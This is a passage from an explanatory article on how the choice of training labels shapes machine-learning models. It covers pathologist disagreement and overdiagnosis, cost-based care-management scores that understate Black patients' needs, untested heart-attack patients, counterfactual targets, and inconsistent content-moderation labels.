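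The results for each diagnosis matter more for training a model. A label of "invasive cancer" is about as reliable as a human label can be, but a label of "atypia" depends heavily on who looked at the slide. The three experts, working alone, all agreed on only 180 of the 240 biopsies. For 17 disputed biopsies, the diagnosis the panel reached after discussion was not the most common one among the participants. No further test could establish who was right about those, because the disagreement is over where to draw a line through a continuous range of abnormalities.

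Developers still need a label for each slide. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* trained software to classify 240 digital breast slides, using the consensus of three experienced pathologists as the label. A consensus removes much of the variation between individual pathologists, but not a shared tendency to set the boundary between diagnoses in a certain place.

Where pathologists draw the line between atypia and DCIS can determine whether a woman is told that she has cancer. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of evidence on renaming the mildest form of DCIS, notes that pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study misclassified atypia as DCIS 17.1% of the time, but benign tissue only 2.2% of the time.

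### Cancers that would never cause harm

Even if pathologists always agreed, a more basic problem would remain. In *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, Riboldi (2020) explains the argument of the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician Gilbert Welch that there is no single right answer to what counts as cancer. Cells can meet every criterion for cancer under a microscope and still never cause symptoms or death. Patients care whether a tumour will affect the length or quality of their lives. If a model is meant to predict that, a pathologist's diagnosis is another proxy.

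Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Srivastava, Koay and colleagues (2019), in *Cancer overdiagnosis*, distinguish it from a false positive, in which the patient has no cancer. An overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that meets the definition of cancer, so a biopsy confirms the finding and an evaluation based on biopsies counts it as a success. The patient may then go through surgery, radiotherapy or chemotherapy that cannot help them.

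Such tumours are common. Autopsies of American men in their seventies who had died of other causes found prostate cancer in 36% of white men and 51% of Black men. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that about 25% of breast cancers found by mammography and 50% to 60% of prostate cancers found by the PSA blood test are overdiagnosed. These estimates are uncertain. Observational studies of breast screening have produced figures from 5% to 50%, and three randomised trials gave 11% to 22%.

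Screening also finds slow-growing tumours more easily than fast ones, because they remain detectable without causing symptoms for longer. Detection of DCIS in the United States, for example, rose from 10 to 79 cases per 100,000 women between the late 1970s and 2008–2012. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that if half of the additional cases would have become invasive, invasive cancer should have fallen by about 35 cases per 100,000. Instead it rose from 217 to 281. Other causes may have pushed up invasive cancer over those decades, but the lack of a decline suggests that many of the DCIS cases would never have progressed.

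Better agreement with pathologists can therefore increase overdiagnosis. Suppose that a screened population has 10 tumours that will cause harm and 30 that won't, and that a pathologist would call all 40 cancer. One model finds 60% of each kind, or 6 harmful tumours and 18 harmless ones. A more sensitive model finds 90% of each, or 9 and 27. Three more people get a chance of useful treatment, but nine more get treatment they don't need. If there were instead one harmless tumour for every three harmful ones, which is closer to the estimate for mammography, the same improvement would help three people for each one it overdiagnosed. Sensitivity measured against biopsies would rise from 60% to 90% in both cases.

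Adamson and Welch also worry that if software makes reading images faster and cheaper, doctors may order more of them and so find more harmless tumours, even if the software is no more sensitive than a person.

A label that includes the tumour's grade gets closer to the target, because low-grade prostate tumours seldom spread or kill. In the prostate study, Bhattacharya and colleagues classed tumours as aggressive or indolent. To avoid missing dangerous cancers, they called a whole tumour aggressive if at least 1% of its area looked aggressive, so 80 of the pathologist's 86 training tumours counted as aggressive. The SPCNet network trained on them identified none of the 61 indolent tumours in the second group as indolent. When the researchers labelled each pixel separately, the network identified about a third of the indolent tumours. But even a good label for grade describes the tissue as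 it is now, and can't guarantee how a tumour will behave.

### Disagreement as a third answer

Adamson and Welch propose adding a category between "cancer" and "not cancer". A diverse panel of pathologists would examine every training slide. Slides they all call cancer would get one label, slides they all call healthy a second, and slides they disagree on a third. Software trained on these labels could identify borderline tissue instead of forcing it into one of the other two categories. Pathologists would look more closely at those cases, and oncologists could consider less aggressive treatment.

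This is a sensible use of information that a majority vote discards. In Elmore and colleagues' study, it would have separated atypia, on which pathologists often differ, from invasive cancer, on which they rarely do. It also requires only more readings of each slide, rather than years of waiting.

A larger panel puts more cases in the middle category. If each pathologist recognises an invasive cancer 96% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three will unanimously recognise about 88% of such cancers, but a panel of ten only about 66%. Developers would need to fix the number of pathologists or label each case with the share who say "cancer".

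A more serious difficulty is that disagreement among pathologists does not show that a lesion is harmless. They may disagree about one that turns out to be dangerous. The third category would let software mark doubtful slides as doubtful, and it might prevent some unnecessary treatment. But it would not help with tumours, such as some prostate cancers, that every pathologist would call cancer even though they would never cause harm.

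### Waiting for the outcome

The label closest to Adamson and Welch's target would record whether a tumour eventually caused illness or death. A network trained on it could learn which features of an image or slide predict harm, including features that pathologists do not use. In the knee study, researchers did something similar on a small scale when they checked the network's score against pain at later visits.

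Such labels take a long time to collect. Some cancers take decades to cause symptoms, and by then hospitals may be using different scanners. The harm a tumour does also depends on the patient. A slow-growing cancer might kill a healthy man of 55 but make no difference to a man of 85 with heart failure, so the same slide could correctly have two different labels.

Treatment is the larger obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues explain that doctors treat most patients with early cancers, so nobody finds out how those cancers would have developed untreated. Suppose surgeons remove tumours from 100 patients, 50 of whom would otherwise have died of them, and surgery cures 40 of those 50. Follow-up will show 10 deaths and 90 survivors. A developer who labels the survivors' tumours "harmless" will be wrong about 40 of them. A network trained on these labels would learn which tumours kill people despite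 surgery, and it could give its most reassuring scores to dangerous tumours that surgery cures. If doctors withheld surgery because of those scores, patients with those tumours would die.

Men with low-grade prostate cancer often choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and treat it only if it progresses. Their records show how tumours develop without immediate treatment, but mostly tumours that doctors considered low-risk, and they reveal little about the ones that doctors remove at once.

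Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing whole groups. A group screened more intensively than the other will have more diagnosed cancers at first. If screening has only brought diagnoses forward, the other group catches up over the following years as its tumours cause symptoms. Any excess that remains after long enough follow-up is an estimate of overdiagnosis, provided that the two groups have had similar screening since. Such a trial can't identify which patients were overdiagnosed, so it provides no labels for training. It can test software trained on biopsies, but two years of follow-up, as in the Swedish trial, is too short to show how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

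## Medical records as labels: costs, diagnoses and who gets tested

Hospitals and insurers already hold the diagnoses, test results, bills and dates of death of millions of patients. A developer can train on these records without having someone interpret images or following new patients for decades. But most entries in a medical record exist only because somebody made a decision, so a label that looks like a fact about a patient's body can also depend on how patients and doctors behave.

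Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, demonstrated this with strokes. A stroke is brain damage caused by a blocked or burst blood vessel. In hospital data, a stroke is a diagnosis code that appears only if the patient sought care, a doctor tested for a stroke, and somebody entered the diagnosis.

A model trained on such data to predict strokes found that the strongest predictors included a previous stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as doctors would expect. They also included accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis. One or two of these may have a biological link to stroke, but colon cancer screening does not cause strokes. A more likely explanation is that people who see a doctor about their sinuses or get screened for cancer also see a doctor when one side of their face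 goes numb, so their strokes are recorded. The records often miss strokes in other people.

Let $Y$ be the recorded diagnosis and $Y^*$ the actual stroke. If doctors rarely record strokes that did not happen, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid X) = P(Y^*=1 \mid X)\; s(X)\; d(X)\; c(X)$$

Here $s(X)$ is the chance that a patient with a stroke seeks care, $d(X)$ is the chance that a doctor then tests for and diagnoses it, and $c(X)$ is the chance that the diagnosis reaches the database. Suppose a woman who avoids doctors has a 2% risk of a stroke, and a stroke would have a 38% chance of reaching the records. A second woman, who sees doctors often, has a 1.5% risk, and a stroke would have an 86% chance of reaching the records. A model that predicts records perfectly gives the first woman 0.76% and the second 1.29%, so it ranks the second woman as higher risk even though she is less likely to have a stroke.

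The same problem arose earlier with readers who missed faint tumours more often than obvious ones. Medical records make it worse because the inputs come from the same visits as the labels. A list of past diagnoses reveals far more than an X-ray about how often someone goes to the doctor, and a model can use it to predict whose illnesses doctors will find.

Doctors misdiagnose 17.5% of strokes, according to *Burden of Harm from Diagnostic Error Still High* (2023), a trade-press summary of research on misdiagnosis. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) used later events to identify strokes in Florida that the first diagnosis had missed. They found that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained on first diagnoses would therefore tend to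 underestimate Black patients' risk of stroke.

### Health costs as a measure of medical need

Spending depends on access to care too. Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

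The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The training label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

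Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. The measurements matter because the count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, which can miss illness in people who see doctors less. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true difference in illness would be larger than the count suggests.

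Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated who would have qualified without this disparity. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to swap would have been equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

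### Why accurate cost predictions hid the problem

A standard test for bias is to check whether people with equal scores have equal outcomes, whatever their race. The algorithm passed this test when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. A developer who saw these results would conclude that the algorithm treated the two groups almost equally, or even that it slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

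The problem is that Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If a Black patient with five conditions and a white patient with four will each cost \$10,000, an accurate cost predictor has to give them the same score. A better network or more claims data would only make it do so more reliably. Removing race from the inputs doesn't help either, because the difference is in the label.

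Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more, \$8,442 a year on average against \$7,540. Because their average cost was higher, cost did not look like a measure that would put them at a disadvantage.

All these patients had insurance, so a lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that race can affect care directly, through discrimination or patients' distrust of doctors. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they had a Black doctor. Black patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues also had lower costs for specialists and planned surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

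The manufacturer's choice of cost as the label was conventional. The programme aims partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Cost would be the right label for an insurer that wanted only to forecast next year's spending, but the hospital wanted to find people who needed help. For that purpose, both the algorithm and the industry's usual test were flawed because they focused on cost rather than need.

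### Training on illness instead of cost

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among those held back from training.

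| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly on the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The model trained on illness identifies almost as much of the avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, so the hospital would lose little of the savings it hoped for by using it.

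The 26.7% is well below the earlier simulation's 46.5%. That simulation compared patients by the conditions they actually had during the year, but a model has only the previous year's data. The 46.5% is better understood as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, since little else had changed. Because the experiment used existing data, it does not show whether patients chosen in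 this way became healthier.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Every patient has a cost, even if it is zero, but many other labels exist only for people whom a doctor chose to test. Researchers call this problem selective labels. With heart attacks, for example, emergency doctors see many people with chest pain, nausea or shortness of breath and have to decide which of them might have a new blockage in a heart artery.

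In his slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer asks which variable an AI is predicting when it predicts a heart attack. One candidate label is troponin, a protein that leaks from dying heart muscle, but troponin can also rise when something other than a blockage damages the heart. The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so doctors don't use it on everyone.

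Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used all 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital from 2010 to 2015. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict test results from what was known when the doctor decided whether to test, and used the rest to look for doctors' mistakes.

Over-testing was the easier mistake to establish, because tested patients have results. The average test cost \$89,714 for each year of life it saved, which would normally count as good value, but this figure varied widely between patients. When the researchers sorted patients by predicted risk, 62% of tests cost more than \$150,000 per year of life saved.

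Under-testing is harder to prove. The model predicted a high risk for many untested patients, but it was trained only on patients whom doctors had tested, and the doctors might have had good reasons not to test the others. They could see how a patient looked and read the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that the main model did not have. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the recordings for a subset of patients with ECGs, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The original predictions were therefore too high for these patients, and a developer who used those predictions to fill in the missing test results would have trained the next model on exaggerated risks.

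They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients afterwards. An untreated blockage often leads to a further heart attack, a dangerous heart rhythm or death, though these can also happen without one. In the study's mathematical framework, if $\mu$ is the rate of such events among patients without a blockage and $\zeta$ is the increase that an untreated blockage causes, then for a group of untested patients

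$$P(\text{event}) = \mu + \zeta\, P(\text{blockage})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\mu$ is 1% and $\zeta$ is 20 percentage points. A group in which 3% of patients have an event then has a blockage rate of about 10%. This rate can show whether doctors were right to leave a group untested. If their private information was good, the untested patients who appeared high-risk should have had few events. The rate can't be used to label individuals, because it doesn't show which patients had a blockage.

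In the 30 days after the visit, high-risk untested patients had major cardiac events at a rate well above the level at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of these events were fatal. The analysis focused on patients who were fit enough for invasive treatment, so frailty is unlikely to explain why they weren't tested. A large share had not had an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Doctors order ECGs at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, so it seems that they didn't consider it in these patients.

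The best evidence comes from a natural experiment. Staff on some emergency shifts order more tests than staff on others, and patients can't choose their shift. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. Among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die over the next year, a reduction of 32%. This comparison relies on patients being similar from shift to shift, and their recorded characteristics largely were. It also relies on the model picking out a group that benefits from tests, but its risk estimates don't have to be correct.

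The existence of undertesting is much more certain than its extent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't was between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number who were tested, depending on the policy they simulated.

Doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. A network trained to predict whom doctors test would learn these habits. One trained on test results would do better, but would learn little about the kinds of patient doctors rarely test. Paying doctors to test less would not correct their errors, because doctors on low-testing shifts also tested fewer high-risk patients.

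### Five ways for a record to differ from the target

Guerdan and colleagues place these cases in a single causal diagram. In it, a person's recorded characteristics $X$ and any unrecorded information $Z$ influence a decision $D$, such as whether to test or treat. $Z$ might be the patient's appearance or an ECG missing from the dataset. The decision can then influence both the target $Y^*$ and the recorded proxy $Y$. They use the term "target variable bias" for the resulting differences between what decision-makers want to know and what the data contain, and they identify five sources of it.

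| Source | How it arises | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from the target | Costs understate Black patients' needs |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Treatment prevents a death that would otherwise have occurred |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only after certain decisions | Only tested patients have a catheterisation result |
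| Selection bias | Patients' characteristics influence the decision, so labelled cases are not typical | Doctors test people with chest pain more often |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome | A normal ECG makes a doctor less likely to test, and the patient is at lower risk |

When the decision has no effect on the target, the only problem is measurement error. For example, a radiologist who labels an archived X-ray does not change whether the patient had pneumonia that day. Records of care can have all five problems at once, so they are often harder to interpret than a radiologist's reading, even though they seem more objective.

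The framework also separates measurement from prediction, two steps that developers usually treat as one. They first decide how to estimate $Y^*$ from the available records, then train a model to predict that estimate. Held-back data test only the prediction step. A developer who uses cost as the label has made a measurement decision, perhaps without noticing, to treat need as equal to cost.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks on the first step. One is to train on one proxy and test on others, as in the experiments with costs and chronic conditions. Another is to calculate how large the label errors would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The simplest is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which researchers developed for child welfare screening. People using it ask what would still worry them if the model predicted its label perfectly. A perfect predictor of cost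 would still give sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white ones, and a perfect predictor of doctors' testing decisions would still miss the same heart attacks the doctors missed. The test depends on someone taking part who knows how the records were made.

### Outcomes under a different decision

Even a complete and accurate record can be the wrong label. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network did this well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program, trained on the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors explained that they worried about patients with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where many survived who might otherwise have died.

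Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, points out that the labels correctly recorded who died under the care each patient received. The doctors, however, wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and argues that it is common because medical decisions usually depend on counterfactuals, meaning what would happen under conditions that may differ from the actual ones.

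Suppose that pneumonia kills 20% of asthma patients who stay at home, 5% of those in intensive care, and 10% of other patients who stay at home. If all the asthma patients went to intensive care and all the others stayed at home, the recorded death rates would be 5% for asthma patients and 10% for the others. A hospital that used these rates to decide whom to admit would send home the asthma patients, who are twice as likely as the others to die there. More accurate death certificates would not correct this error, because the records would still not show how many of the asthma patients would have died at home.

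Tal makes the same argument about diagnosis. In the United States, Black patients with skin cancer are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so a collection of biopsies may contain few early cancers from Black patients. This could happen even if every biopsy result were correct and the collection accurately reflected medical practice. But a doctor deciding whether to order a test wants to know what a prompt and reliable examination would find, which differs from what usual practice has found. Tal concludes that developers should report a model's accuracy relative to such counterfactual targets instead of the share of labels it matches.

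To follow that advice, developers must say which counterfactual they mean, and "the same care for everyone" is too imprecise. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to predict the risk of death both at home and in hospital. Admission does not improve the survival chances of a patient whose risk is 30% in either place, but it greatly helps one whose risk is 20% at home and 5% in hospital. The care management programme has the same problem. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra help, so even a perfect count of chronic conditions is only a proxy for that benefit.

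No record shows how a patient would have fared under different care, but researchers can sometimes estimate this from patients who received that care. Guerdan and colleagues developed a method for outcomes that treatment affects and the records measure badly. It extends the earlier correction for known error rates by letting those rates differ from one decision to another.

To predict how pneumonia patients would do at home, the developer trains only on those who stayed at home, and uses the error rates for that group to correct the loss. These patients are not typical of everyone with pneumonia, so the method also gives each one a weight:

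$$w(x) = \frac{P(T=t)}{P(T=t \mid X=x)}$$

Here $T$ is the decision the patient received, and $t$ is the decision of interest, in this case staying at home. If half of all patients stayed at home but only a tenth of those with asthma did, each asthma patient at home has a weight of 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. The weighted group at home then has the same proportion of asthma patients as the whole population.

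In the simulation described earlier, a model trained on the true outcomes without accounting for treatment was right only about 61% of the time, so accurate labels were not enough. When the error rates were known, correcting the labels without using the weights gave an accuracy of 67% to 69%, and adding the weights raised it by five to seven percentage points. Guerdan and colleagues also used data from two randomised experiments, on health insurance in Oregon and on job training, but they added the label errors themselves because the actual errors were unknown.

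They also found signs that error rates vary with treatment. In the care management data, they used high cost as a yes-or-no indicator of medical need.

| Patients | False-positive rate of the cost label | False-negative rate of the cost label |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled in the programme | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% |

Enrolled patients plausibly have higher costs because they receive closer attention, whether or not they are very ill. Selection may also contribute, since the algorithm picked people with high predicted costs. Either way, one pair of error rates for the whole population would be wrong for the people in the programme.

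The method depends on three strong assumptions: the error rates are the same for all patients who receive the same treatment, every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, and the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The pneumonia case could easily violate the last two. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, there would be nobody at home to learn from. If a few stayed at home because they looked unusually well, the method would give them a large weight and underestimate the risk for the rest. A randomised trial would avoid both problems, but few hospitals would agree to send asthma patients home at random.

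### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers who cannot change the label can still choose the inputs. When the label is a proxy, adding an input normally improves predictions of the proxy but can make predictions of the target worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. The usual advice to include every available input, because a model can learn to ignore what doesn't help, can therefore fail.

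Their main example is the risk that someone who has been arrested will commit another crime. Courts want to predict crimes, but the data record only arrests, and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. In a hypothetical case, two neighbourhoods are of equal size, and half the residents in each are persistent offenders and half are occasional ones. In the heavily policed neighbourhood, the chance of arrest in a given year is 80% for a persistent offender and 40% for an occasional one. In the other, the chances are 40% and 10%.

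| Residents arrested last year | Share who are persistent offenders | Chance of arrest this year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | 67% | 67% |
| Lightly policed neighbourhood | 80% | 34% |

An arrest is stronger evidence of persistent offending where police make fewer arrests. Among people with the same record, those in the lightly policed neighbourhood are therefore more likely to be persistent offenders but less likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood in a model's data improves its arrest predictions but makes it rank these people in the wrong order for offending. Without that information, the model gives them all a score of 57%, which is less accurate for arrests but doesn't reverse the order.

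The general result compares two models trained on the proxy, one with the inputs $X$ alone and the other with $Z$ as well. Write $M_X$ and $M_{X,Z}$ for their outputs. The proof implies that adding $Z$ changes the average squared error about the target by

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(M_{X,Z} \mid X)\big] - 2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(M_{X,Z},\, Y^* \mid X)\big]$$

The first term measures how much $Z$ moves the predictions among people with the same $X$, and it is never negative. The covariance in the second term is positive if those movements tend to go in the same direction as the target. If the covariance is zero or negative, as in the example, adding $Z$ cannot help and does harm whenever it changes the predictions. In the simplest case, where the output is linear in $Z$, a developer should leave $Z$ out if, among people with the same $X$, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related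 to the target, or the reverse. $Z$ can also do harm when it is positively related to both, if its relation to the target is weak enough.

The usual advice holds when the proxy is the target plus noise unrelated to the inputs. The covariance then equals the variance, and the extra input can only reduce the error. The advice also holds if the neighbourhood itself predicts offending strongly enough. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with 25,918 felony arrests from one US county, simulating the true offences because nobody had recorded them. Whether including the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and crime.

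The care management data allow a better test because they include a measure of health as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version, which protects patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128 that described the patient's current health and excluded past costs, race, sex and age. Among the patients each model would enrol, they counted those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs very well, but they also reflect the differences in access that made cost a poor label.

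Leaving inputs out is a weaker remedy than relabelling, because the smaller model still predicts cost. It is also harder to justify than it looks, because the rule depends on how an input relates to the target, and the records don't include the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people. Even if the group is too small to train a model on, it may be large enough to show which inputs to leave out.

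## Content moderation: predicting moderators or applying the rule

No objective test can settle whether a comment is harassment, so a developer building software to moderate a forum must first choose a target. The target could be what the written policy forbids, what moderators decided in the past, what annotators (people paid to label data) call toxic, or what harms readers.

These can all differ. Imagine a forum whose rules ban attacks on people for their religion but allow swearing.

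| Post | Breaks the written rules? | Moderator's decision | Do annotators call it toxic? | Likely to harm readers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing about a late bus | No | Removed, because of the swear word | Yes | No |
| A polite argument that landlords should refuse tenants of one religion | Yes | Left up, because nobody reported it | No | Yes |
| Cheerful advice to live on 500 calories a day | No | Removed, although no rule covers it | No | Yes |

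A model that predicted one of these columns perfectly would still get at least one post wrong in each of the others.

### Learning from past decisions

The easiest labels to get are in the moderation log, which records every removal and warning. But most posts have no recorded decision. A missing label doesn't mean that somebody checked the post and found it acceptable, just as a missing test result doesn't mean that a patient tested negative.

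In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts from the social network Bluesky, whose moderation service had labelled about 1% of them. They judged that 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts needed a label, and the service had labelled only about one in eight of those. A model trained to treat every unlabelled post as acceptable would learn to leave up whatever the service tends to miss.

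Many of the labels in such a log don't come from people either. The study focused on nine Bluesky labels, and software assigns six of them, including "porn" and "self-harm". Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier called Hive and applies fixed cutoffs to its scores. An image gets the self-harm label only if Hive scores it at least 0.96 for self-harm, so an image that scores 0.95 doesn't get the label even if the problem is obvious to a person. A developer who trains a model on these labels is mostly training it to reproduce Hive's scores and Bluesky's cutoffs.

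Where people do decide, they often decide quickly, and a model can pick up habits such as removing anything with a swear word. Moderators also overrule each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries covering five years on 24 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Moderators disputed one case in seven, and almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. The disputes often concerned trolling or brigading (coordinated raids on a forum), where the user's intent is hard to judge from the post. A model trained on these logs would get similar posts with opposite labels and learn whichever outcome was more common.

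Decisions that were correct at the time can become wrong when the policy changes. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Case as Judge*, using 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the correct label for 10,000 posts, so a model that had learned every old label would have been wrong about one post in five.

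The researchers also tested a real model fine-tuned (trained further) on these posts. They measured its precision, the share of posts it assigned to a category that belonged there, and its recall (sensitivity). Averaged over the four levels, precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% after the policy changed, and recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Errors of this kind are systematic because the exemptions apply to particular kinds of post.

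### Toxic content and forbidden content

Developers can avoid using the moderation log by paying annotators to label posts afresh, but the labels then depend on how the question is worded. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they all apply one belief set out in guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

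Many public datasets poorly match any particular policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a platform that wants to catch only explicit hateful comments against sexual minorities. If annotators used a broad, descriptive definition of hate, their positive examples will also include implicit hate, and a model trained on them will flag comments that the platform allows.

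Majumdar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect its own list of harms in chatbot conversations. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general-purpose model it was built from had an F1 of 0.44 when given Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of a set of posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities, though the researchers thought none of them needed a label. Giving Llama Guard the Bluesky policy raised its F1 only to 0.24, so training it on one set of harms seems to have made it harder to redirect to another.

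### Describing a feature and judging a violation

A developer might try to avoid these problems by splitting the rule into factual questions. If a forum bans threats and obscene language, annotators can say whether a comment contains either, and a simple program can apply the ban. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

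The researchers invented a rule for each of four settings, with three forbidden features per rule, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each setting. One group of participants answered descriptive questions about whether each feature was present, without being told about any rule. If a participant reported at least one feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that participant. Another group read the rule and answered the normative question of whether the item broke it, then indicated which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, which gave 40,000 judgements per condition in every setting.

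| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations implied by the descriptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Meals, for a school | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs, for an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
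| Comments, for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

In all four settings, people were less likely to say that the rule had been broken than to report a feature that would break it. The two conditions should have given the same results if people simply identified the features and applied the rule. Even when participants in the normative condition listed their reasons, they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the descriptive group did.

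The differences were largest for borderline items. The two groups' judgements differed significantly for 37.8% of all the meal pictures, and for 63.3% of those on which at least 20% of the descriptive group disagreed with the rest of that group.

The evidence is weaker for comments, the setting closest to real moderation. The judgements differed significantly for only 3.5% of comments, about as many as a test at the 5% level can produce by chance, although the average shift across all 2,000 comments was far too consistent to be chance. The researchers also selected items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary forum traffic, where most comments don't come close to breaking a rule.

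To test whether people who read the rule judged differently because they knew more about the situation, the researchers ran a third condition that added context to the descriptive questions. A skirt that seems short for an office, for example, might not seem short for a party, so participants were told that the clothes were for an office or school. For comments, they were told that the comments should be respectful. The answers still differed significantly from the normative ones in every setting. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptive answers for meals and dogs. For comments, it increased the share that differed significantly from the normative judgements from about 4% to 10%. The researchers also ruled out two other explanations, finding that it made no significant difference whether the question asked about violation or compliance, or whether people judged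 the violation before or after the features.

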